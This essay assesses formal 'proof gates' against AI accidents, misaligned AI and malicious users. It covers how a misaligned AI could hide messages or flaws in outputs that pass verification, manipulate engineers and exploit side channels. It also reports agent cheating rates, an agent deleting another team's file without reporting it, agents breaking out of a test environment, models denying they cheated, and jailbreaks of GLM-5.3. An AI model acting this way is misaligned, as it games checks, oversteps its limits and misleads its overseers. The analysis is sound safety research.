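The case for a proof gate is strongest where the gate removes the largest share of a risk, but the gate is most valuable where it prevents the most harm that nothing else would have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents would cause 100 units of harm a year and that tests, backups and confirmations prevent 90 of them. A gate that halves the remainder prevents 5 units. If another threat has an expected harm of 1,000 units a year and nobody is reducing it, a gate that removes only 5 per cent prevents 50.

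Companies already have good reason to prevent accidents, which can lose them data, customers and money. Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to the older interface within days of the PocketOS deletion. Airbus verified its flight-control software long before anyone proposed gates for AI. Models are also improving. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a digital wallet, none of the five current models they tested repeated the mistake, though an older and weaker one did. On 63 of the rebuilt cases, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five.

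Many accidents are also recoverable. PocketOS got its data back, as Tom's Hardware reported. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine recoverability, 31 per cent were easy to recover from, 29 per cent took substantial effort and 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. People probably report the painful cases more often, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower, though it is not negligible. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026; the Russian title begins "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Such a loss can ruin a small company, but it doesn't threaten a country.

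Defenders of proof gates can answer that databases are a poor test case. Backups can restore lost data, but an accident in a power grid, a hospital or a weapons system can kill people. The argument from incentives is also weaker there, since a grid operator rarely bears all the losses a blackout causes. Nobody can run three million trials on a live grid during a once-in-a-century storm. Engineers can run them in a simulator, but those tests depend on a model of the world just as a proof does, and the proof at least covers every case within the model.

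This reply seems right, but it supports narrower gates than one might hope. A gate could check that an insulin pump never exceeds a maximum dose, but it could not show that the maximum suits the patient. It could check that an armed drone never fires outside a marked area, but not that the vehicle in the drone's camera is a tank rather than a bus. The worst accidents may well come from this gap between the specification and the world.

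These industries already have safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally strict certification, and they argue that comparably dangerous AI should meet standards at least as strict. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. That improvement did not require proof gates. A gate would probably add most protection against accidents where AI begins to write control software faster than certifiers can examine it, and where one bad command can do irreversible damage.

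## How far do proof gates contain a misaligned AI that acts through its outputs?

An honest mistake can occur anywhere in an output, often in a part the specification covers, but a misaligned AI may deliberately put a flaw where the specification doesn't cover it. If someone asks it for a program, a chip design or a plan for running a power station, it may return something that does the job and also serves an aim nobody gave it.

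Public reports of misaligned AI acting through its outputs are rare. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 15 of them as hidden backdoors and 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can't report a backdoor they haven't found, so the true frequency is unknown. Unlike the case for a gate against accidents, which rests on a record of losses, the case for a gate here rests mostly on what people expect of future systems.

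Advocates nevertheless see guarding against this threat as the main purpose of a gate. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote two of the programme's founding papers, argues in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI can be allowed to run any computation, because only a solution with a valid proof can affect the world. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on why the AI wrote the proof, so nobody has to find out whether the AI is honest or hostile.

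Omohundro also shows how a specification can avoid difficult science. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the gate would keep an AI from making any others, so the gate would not have to work out which sequences are dangerous.

For an AI that steers a physical system, the same essay describes a gate that leaves the AI in charge only while a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state. This condition is easier to check than safety, and the proof has to cover only the next couple of steps, whatever the AI plans to do later.

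### The capability range

Nora Ammann, who wrote the essay, now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. She intends the approach for AIs that are more capable than systems that could significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She expects today's safety tests and safety training to be inadequate in this range, because an AI might exploit human psychology, copy itself to other computers and spread like malware, or carry out research that improves itself. She proposes to contain such an AI and still get useful work out of it, rather than change its goals.

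The world model limits how far a proof gate can contain an AI, because a proof covers only the effects that the model describes. An AI that knew of a physical effect no physicist had discovered could design a chip that has a valid proof but behaves in ways the proof doesn't cover, and a better checker would not prevent this. The AI may not need new physics, since any exploitable effect that the particular model leaves out is enough. Models omit many effects that engineers know well, including timing and heat side channels.

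The best current models have probably reached the lower limit. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and the testers had not deliberately left a way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. An AI that can do this could help a malicious person a good deal.

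### Counting the choices a gate leaves open

Many artifacts usually meet the same specification, so an AI that must pass a gate can still choose among them. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have worried that a very intelligent system could use this freedom to hide messages or harmful effects in work that passes every check. In response, Ammann proposes limiting the number of choices.

If k answers would all pass, the AI's choice among them can convey at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. For example, the two lines of the first payments script can come in either order without changing the result, so their order can convey one bit. A program with ten such pairs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equivalent versions, so the choice among them can convey up to 10 bits.

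If the gate also demands a proof that no other answer meets the specification, then k is 1 and the choice of answer conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI can still decline to answer, and counting refusal as another option gives log₂(k + 1), which is one bit when k is 1. This is Ammann's result that an AI restricted to answers proved unique has at most one bit of influence per question.

Limiting the number of acceptable designs also limits direct harm, although Ammann does not make this argument. Suppose k designs meet the specification, but the specification misses something, so each design has some chance of causing harm, with an average of δ. The k chances add up to kδ and none is negative, so the worst design's chance is at most kδ. A design picked at random causes harm with probability δ, while a hostile AI that knows which design is worst can raise this to as much as kδ. If δ is one in a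 million, 10 bits of choice (k = 1,024) raise the limit to about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, k is over a million, so the limit exceeds 1 and offers no protection. If only one design is acceptable, a hostile AI that answers can do no more harm through its answer than an honest one, because both have to give the same answer.

These amounts add up over many questions. If each of n questions has k acceptable answers, there are kⁿ possible sequences of answers, and the total is n × log₂ k bits. A hundred questions with 1,024 acceptable answers each allow 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. A thousand questions with unique answers also allow up to 1,000 bits, but only if the AI is free to decline any of them. If the operators shut it down after more than ten refusals, it can decline at most ten of the 1,000 questions without being shut down. It can choose those questions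 in about 2.7 × 10²³ ways, which allows roughly 78 bits.

The count must include everything that reaches people or other machines. A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that an AI may take longer or use more energy on some questions than others, and these differences can leak information. A gate can deal with the delay by releasing every answer at a fixed time. The proof is a bigger leak because one fact can have endless proofs, some of them millions of lines long. A gate that passed on the proof with the answer would give the AI far more freedom than the requirement of a unique answer had removed. The checker would have to delete the proof after reading it, or at least share it only with other checkers. This is awkward for a programme that advertises certificates outsiders can audit.

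### Which tasks have one answer

Some requests have only one correct answer, such as adding numbers, sorting a list of numbers, listing a number's prime factors in ascending order, or saying whether a given design obeys a given rule. Requests for software, chip designs or plans almost always have more than one. Even the two-line payments script could be written with different variable names. A trusted tool could rewrite every program in a standard form, which would remove choices of naming and layout but not the choice of method.

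People can make an answer unique by demanding the shortest program that meets the specification and, among equally short ones, the first in alphabetical order. The AI would then have to prove that no shorter program meets the specification, which is usually much harder than the original task and sometimes impossible. It can be easier to change the question to one that has only one answer. For example, people could ask for the lowest possible cost of running a power grid, which is a single number, instead of a schedule that achieves it, since several schedules may tie.

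Where uniqueness can't be achieved, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning the average number of bits it conveys. This is more practical, but low entropy doesn't rule out a harmful choice. If an AI returns the same design 999 times out of 1,000, its choice has very low entropy, yet the remaining design may be the harmful one. To hold whatever the AI intends, a limit must count every answer that would pass, including those the AI has never chosen.

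The one-bit guarantee therefore holds, but it suits an AI that answers precise questions, and most of the work people now give to coding agents is more open-ended. For ordinary software, the gate still enforces every clause of the specification, but the AI can choose from an enormous number of acceptable programs, so the counting argument gives no useful limit.

### Specifications drafted by AI

So far we have assumed that well-meaning people fix the specification in advance. In practice they will want an AI to draft it, because formal specifications are laborious to write. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that getting the specification right is the main difficulty, since only the user can say whether it is correct.

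One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. Automated tests revealed the gap, which was fixed by also requiring every element found in both lists to appear in the result.

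Requiring a proof that only one result meets the specification would have exposed this gap too. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the original specification accepts five results: an empty list, 2 alone, 3 alone, and 2 and 3 in either order. The repaired specification accepts only the last two, and adding a clause that requires ascending order leaves only "2, 3". An AI asked to prove that "2, 3" was the only acceptable result would have failed until somebody added the missing clauses.

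However, a specification can allow only one correct answer and still be the wrong specification. Lahiri also considers a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurred twice. If the numbers must stay in order of first appearance, each reading has exactly one correct answer, and an AI could prove uniqueness for either. An AI that drafted the specification could choose the reading that suited it before the gate checked anything.

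Researchers have methods for catching bad specifications. The tests that found the empty-list gap start from known correct results, alter them, and count how many of the altered results the specification rejects. They also found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. Another method, TiCoder, looks for inputs on which candidate programs produce different results and asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, those who used it judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often.

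These results are encouraging about accidents but are weaker evidence about misalignment. Lahiri wants the altered results to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make. An AI that left a gap on purpose would have no reason to make it resemble those mistakes. Moon and Varshney's empty safety rule passed their quality checks even though there was no hostile intent behind it.

In her essay, Ammann opposes having AI write the world models by itself, because this would expose people to its misalignment as well as its errors. She wants specialised AI systems to assist human experts, who can still read the result. Some kinds of help need less trust than others. If an AI points out that the payments specification allows a transfer to overdraw an account, an engineer can check this in a minute, whatever the AI's motives. If the AI reports that the specification has no gaps left,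 the engineer has to trust the report. An AI can also keep quiet about a gap it has noticed, so the absence of warnings is also weak evidence that the specification is complete.

Human readers have more to check as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is funding tools to help people examine both. Until such tools exist, the amount of work a gate can safely let through depends on how much formal text a few experts can read carefully.

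### Conversation and manipulation

An AI that writes code for a company usually also talks to the company's engineers. It explains its designs, answers questions and recommends what to do next. Proof gates do not cover these conversations. Ammann does not offer her approach for chatbots, but the AIs she wants to contain include some that could exploit human psychology. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed to this tension and asked whether anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology.

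The phrase "sound overapproximation" comes from Ammann's account of world models and means a description that may be vague but is never wrong. For example, a model might only put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting its value, and a proof can rely on that limit. For manipulation, the equivalent would be a statement such as "no message of this kind can persuade an engineer to switch off the gate", true for every engineer and every such message. The critic doubted that anyone could supply one. The critic wanted advocates to say so more directly if their real proposal was not to build such AIs. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work would be covered if the proposal was to limit them to tasks with provably unique answers.

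Another commenter replied, partly in jest, that the counting argument already contains an answer. If nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits, and each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, then stopping before N uses prevents manipulation. The argument is valid, but the commenter also noted that nobody knows a good value for N, that a thousand hostile bits in one minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, and that drugs and diseases affect the mind too, so the physical surroundings would also need proofs.

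The critic's argument seems stronger. The reply excludes manipulation by excluding conversation, which leaves people with something like a very powerful calculator. That would be valuable for some work, but companies like AI systems that explain themselves. A misaligned AI could use those explanations, which the gate doesn't check, to convince an engineer to approve a weak specification or run the next script without the gate.

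### How often present models cheat

Nobody knows how many current models have hidden aims of the kind these arguments suppose. Researchers can measure how often an AI passes a check without doing the intended task, a milder problem they call reward hacking or cheating.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors", 2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent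 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of this cheating did not target a scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A gate with a clause protecting files in use would have blocked this deletion, just as it would block an accidental one. The rates come from a fixed set of scenarios and may be higher or lower in daily use, but 0.8 per cent is not negligible for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day.

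According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models that the UK's AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks also cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope or against an explicit rule as cheating, and had not prompted the models to cheat. It treats its figures as lower limits because the automated monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases.

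An AI can also cheat by bypassing a check. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A proof gate on the agents' submitted answers would not have prevented the break-in, because it would have checked only those answers.

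*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens after a check catches a cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong value.

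When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent when they could read a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read every submission. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated.

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The results can be read slightly more favourably, because 34 per cent is far below 94. It is also close to the 33 per cent who cheated in the first round of another experiment, when they had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted but had not yet seen anyone's work. Some of the 59 might therefore have cheated anyway. It is safer to conclude that catching a cheat did not bring cheating back down to the low rate among agents working alone.

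Cheating could carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared (39 against 32 per cent), so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though the same model cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one bad test, and in most of the experiments the experimenter planted the first cheat.

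### Changing the AI or blocking its output

A proof gate would have done better than Vaid's tests against the usual trick, in which a program recognises a test input and returns the expected value. Such a program passes the test, but it has no valid proof if the specification requires the right result for every input. The gate would not have helped with the underlying fault, because Vaid's bad test is a small, wrong specification. If a formal specification required the same wrong value, no correct program would have a valid proof, and the gate would reject the honest agents' programs and accept only programs that gave the wrong result.

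ARIA makes a larger claim about using proof checkers in training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that a trusted checker gives feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" than tests, because the AI must prove its code correct in all cases. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that pass a check, so a model that finds a way to pass without doing the work is rewarded and learns to do it again. *A list of core AI safety problems* applies the same reasoning to goals, saying that a property tested in only some situations may fail in others, and that only an argument about all situations can rule this out.

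If the claim is right, proof checkers could weaken the disposition itself. This matters because cheating may spread to other behaviour. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Fewer chances to cheat in training might then mean less misalignment later. That hope is reasonable, but ARIA supports it with an argument and not an experiment. Training also amounts to a very long search for any flaw that earns a reward. The empty-list specification would reward a program that does nothing, and a training set-up that trusted compiled results could have rewarded proofs built on the Lean bug that Trail of Bits found. Even if a model learns not to cheat in its proofs, it may still be dishonest in conversation.

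A gate installed after training can't have even this effect, because it doesn't change the weights. That may not matter for the outputs the gate covers. If the gate's specification is complete, a model that cheats 60 per cent of the time can't get more bad programs accepted than one that cheats 1 per cent of the time, though it will have more programs rejected. This is what advocates mean when they say that a gate needs no trust, and they are right about outputs covered by a complete specification.

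The AI's disposition matters again once the specification has a gap, especially if the AI is allowed to keep trying. Suppose each hostile attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a gap. The chance that at least one of m independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999ᵐ, which is about 63 per cent for a thousand attempts. An AI that studies the specification would probably need fewer. Operators can limit the number of attempts, but a rejection shows only that no valid proof arrived. The same thing happens when an honest AI can't find a proof in time, so a strict limit also blocks useful work.

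ARIA no longer presents the approach as independent of alignment. Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that the programme assumes AI agents can help a great deal without blind trust, but that how much they can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme monitors whether alignment methods hold up as AI advances, and treats as open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

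People can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, but drafting specifications, building world models and looking for gaps all go better with an AI that is trying to help. A gate also can't make an AI produce anything. If a misaligned system runs a power grid and declines to supply a plan on the coldest evening of the year, the gate has nothing to reject, and the power stays on only if the operators have kept another way to run the grid.

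## Can a proof gate stop an authorised user who means harm?

Suppose the AI does exactly what its user wants, and the user is a criminal. A proof shows that an artifact meets its specification, but an authorised user often writes that specification, so a harmful program can be provably correct.

Take a criminal with an ordinary paid account who asks an AI for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. The specification says that for every file f and key k, encrypting the file and then decrypting it with the same key returns f exactly:

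D(k, E(k, f)) = f

Suppose a criminal who is authorised to use an AI asks it for a program that encrypts files, with a proof that the key will restore them. A hospital would want the same guarantee for its backups, but the criminal plans to run the program on the hospital's files and sell it the key. The AI writes the program, the proof is valid, and the gate lets the program through. The proof may even help the criminal a little, because victims have more reason to pay if they can rely on getting their files back.

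### Who writes the specification

If the user writes the whole specification, the gate gives no protection against that user. It still catches the user's mistakes, but when the user means harm, catching them only helps the user do it.

A provider can do better by adding prohibitions that users can't remove. If U is the user's specification and P is the provider's, the gate accepts a program only with a proof that it meets both. Every accepted program then meets P, whatever the criminal writes in U. If U requires something that P forbids, no program can meet both, and the gate rejects everything the AI submits.

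How much this achieves depends on where the artifact runs. Suppose P lets a program change only the account holder's files. If the program runs on the provider's machines, the gate can check who owns each file and stop the criminal from changing anyone else's. But the criminal could download the program, delete the ownership check and run the rest on the hospital's network. Prohibitions are therefore much more effective for actions that an AI takes through the gate than for artifacts that users take away.

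In the strictest arrangement, an outside body controls the specification instead of the user or the provider. It keeps a list of permitted outputs, and the gate blocks everything else. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that secure hardware enforce "provable meta-contracts", which are rules about how other rules may change, such as a fixed voting procedure. A criminal user then has no say in the specification. But the protection depends on whoever controls the list, and it fails if that is a government that means harm.

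Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their approach "can also eliminate misuse", because no malicious user can coax an AI into doing harm that it provably cannot do. This is true as worded, but it covers only the harms that somebody has specified. They expect society to agree on safety standards for AI, as it does for new drugs, and hardware makers to enforce them automatically. The claim therefore assumes that somebody other than the user writes the important clauses of the specification, and that those clauses can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

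### The dual-use argument

A dual-use artifact is one that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, like the encryption program. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that dual use defeats most attempts to build an AI model that nobody can misuse. Their target is models that refuse requests, but the argument carries over to proof gates. It has four steps:

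1. Whether an artifact does harm depends on facts about its use, such as who runs it, on what, and with whose permission.
2. A test of the artifact doesn't include those facts, and a malicious user can withhold them.
3. If a malicious user and an honest one ask for the same artifact, the test therefore gives both the same answer.
4. So the test must either let the attack through or block the legitimate work.

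Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful part is in the attachment, which is not in the model's input. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context afterwards.

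The third step holds even more strongly for a gate than for a model. A model might respond differently because of a suspicious remark elsewhere in the conversation, but a checker's verdict depends only on the specification, the artifact and the proof. The hospital and the criminal therefore get the same verdict if they submit the same three things.

The second step is easier to dispute, because a gate can sometimes get the missing facts from another source. Suppose a security company asks an AI agent to test a website for weaknesses. The provider could first ask the company to place a secret code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. The gate could then block every action aimed at any other site, which would distinguish a permitted test from an attack. This works for attacks that the agent carries out itself, but not for an attack program that the user downloads.

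It would be hard to prove that a downloaded program can't attack other systems, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Proving that the program itself resists attack requires only a description of the program and its inputs.

How bad the choice in the fourth step is depends on the artifact. Let h be the share of requests that come from people who will misuse it, d the average harm of a misuse, and b the average benefit of a legitimate use. Blocking the artifact prevents h × d of harm per request and loses (1 − h) × b of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if

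d / b > (1 − h) / h

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, total harm exceeds total good only if a misuse does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Few emails or encryption programs come near that ratio.

### Artifacts that escape the argument

The calculation changes if almost every use is harmful, because h is then close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject has consented. They now treat such images as a dual-use problem, but think many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nude images because the lost benefit is small.

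Blocking can also be right when most requests are honest but a single misuse could be catastrophic. The smallpox virus genome has a few legitimate uses, but d is enormous, and the few laboratories with good reason to work on it could apply for permission. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket rules about where safety measures belong and argues that some make sense at the level of the model. The inequality supports that view because its result depends heavily on the artifact.

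A proof gate also needs a formal description of what to block. A gate could compare a picture with a list of known illegal pictures, but nobody has a formal definition that would catch every new illegal picture. DNA suits a gate better because a sequence is a string written in four letters, which a program can compare exactly with an entry on a list, and because some sequences are dangerous enough to justify blocking them for nearly everyone. This is probably why DNA synthesis has become the standard example in disputes about provable safety.

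### DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads the virus with drones. They want proofs from chips, drones and DNA synthesisers, which make physical DNA from a supplied sequence. They also want the design AI to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

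Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that we should not expect such proofs soon. Dickson says that to predict exactly what a new virus will do to people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the measurements needed to start the simulation. A multi-year Google project mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

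Dickson adds that today's synthesisers come with no formal guarantee that they can't make smallpox. Such a guarantee would be very valuable even without AI, so somebody would probably have produced one already if it were practical. A rough estimate would be a poor substitute, because even a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen is alarming.

Omohundro replied that the gate would only have to enforce a biosafety board's list of permitted sequences. That is a much easier task, but Dickson had some reason to read the proposal more ambitiously. One reason is the phrase "provably safe for humans". Another is that Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The same paper includes among its easier, near-term goals synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's argument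 is strong against the bioengineering agent but has little force against a list of permitted sequences.

With a list, the statement to prove is short: for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is on the approved list. Omohundro also suggests that the board could sign approved sequences cryptographically and the machine would check the signature. Neither proof involves any biology, so the board has to judge whether each sequence is safe. If it approves a dangerous one, the machine will make it.

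The list would also be strict, because the board can examine only a minute fraction of possible sequences and the machine rejects the rest. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of just 100 letters. A laboratory that designs new proteins would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence. A list of forbidden sequences would cause fewer delays, but it would let through any dangerous sequence the board had not thought of.

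In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the guaranteed safe AI architecture doesn't solve the problem and has "just moved it around a bit". This is a fair description of the approved list, which moves the hard question from the machine to the board. But the move is itself useful against misuse, because without the list, whoever owns the machine decides what it makes.

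Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the gate answer part of the biological question with a sound overapproximation of how viruses infect people. To infect a person, a virus has to get into a human cell. The gate would therefore pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in. Each model would cover only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone, and the gate doesn't need to model what it would do inside the body. If we invent round numbers of 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, the gate would need 150,000 small calculations instead of a simulation of 36 trillion cells.

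The drawback is that the gate rejects everything it can't clear. Some gene therapies need to enter human cells, and Ammann says the method would rule out some helpful ones. Many useful drugs also bind to proteins on the cell surface. She therefore suggests a further stage, in which scientists build a collection of antibodies that neutralise the suspect proteins. Machines would then reject only the fragments for which no antibody can work, while a monitoring system would watch for the others in the environment. She acknowledges that all this is too hard at present.

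Ammann's proof would show that no pair of proteins in the model lets the virus into a cell. Biologists would still have to judge whether the model misses any real interactions, and whether entry by a virus is the only route worth blocking. Dickson mentions another route, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells. Somebody would also have to decide how many useful therapies to give up for the sake of caution, which no proof can settle.

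Both proposals assume that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson doubts that anyone could confirm this without taking the machine apart. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase a device's secret keys if they detect tampering. These measures would make an attack harder, but in a misuse case the attacker may own the machine and be able to work on it in private for months. Using an older machine would be easier still. Omohundro himself notes that synthesisers with no control over what they make sell for a few thousand dollars.

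### Refusals, monitoring and identity checks

Providers already have other ways to deal with the criminal who wants the encryption program. They can train the AI to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use their accounts, or check who a customer is before giving access.

An AI that refuses can take the whole conversation into account, so it may turn down a criminal who mentions a ransom, but it will probably give the program to one who doesn't. Users can also trick a model into ignoring its training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, but it shows how widely the strength of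 refusals can vary.

A user can't get around a clause in a proof gate's specification by persuasion, whereas a clever enough story may always get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. However, a model can also refuse to give advice in ordinary prose, for which a gate has no specification.

Monitoring can draw on more evidence than a proof gate can. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and perhaps an actual attack that used the AI's output. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and some warning sign is 20 times as common among malicious accounts as among honest ones. An account that shows the sign once has odds of 20 to 9,999, or about a 0.2 per cent chance of being malicious. With three independent signs of that strength, the odds rise to 8,000 to 9,999, or about 44 per cent. By the earlier inequality,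 blocking is then worthwhile if a misuse does more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Real warning signs are rarely independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly than this, but a gate that checks each artifact separately can't combine evidence across artifacts.

Monitoring often catches misuse only after the harm is done. If the criminal loses the account after attacking one hospital, that may prevent the next nine attacks, and the risk of prosecution may deter others. But monitoring would be a poor defence against a pathogen, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

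Identity checks supply some of the facts missing from the artifact. Anthropic took this approach in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to Fasano and colleagues, the company gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A public release would have given criminals the same ability. Identity checks are weaker against people who steal a trusted user's account and against trusted users who turn to crime.

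For most software, monitoring and identity checks seem a more promising defence than a gate against an authorised user who means harm, because the important evidence is about the person. A gate adds most where people have already decided who may do what and one violation could be irreversible. For example, a biosafety board can consider who wants a sequence and why before signing it. The gate then ensures that the synthesiser makes only sequences the board has signed, even if its owner wants to make others.

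### Turning to another model

A criminal can avoid all of a provider's defences by going elsewhere, most conveniently to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that once the weights are public, no lab can enforce a guardrail. It reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. When someone runs such a model privately, no provider can monitor their use or check their identity.

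The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out in November. By this measure, a model's lag grows daily until a better open model replaces it.

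The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, but a criminal choosing between products can't use those.

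Even a model several months behind can do a lot of damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

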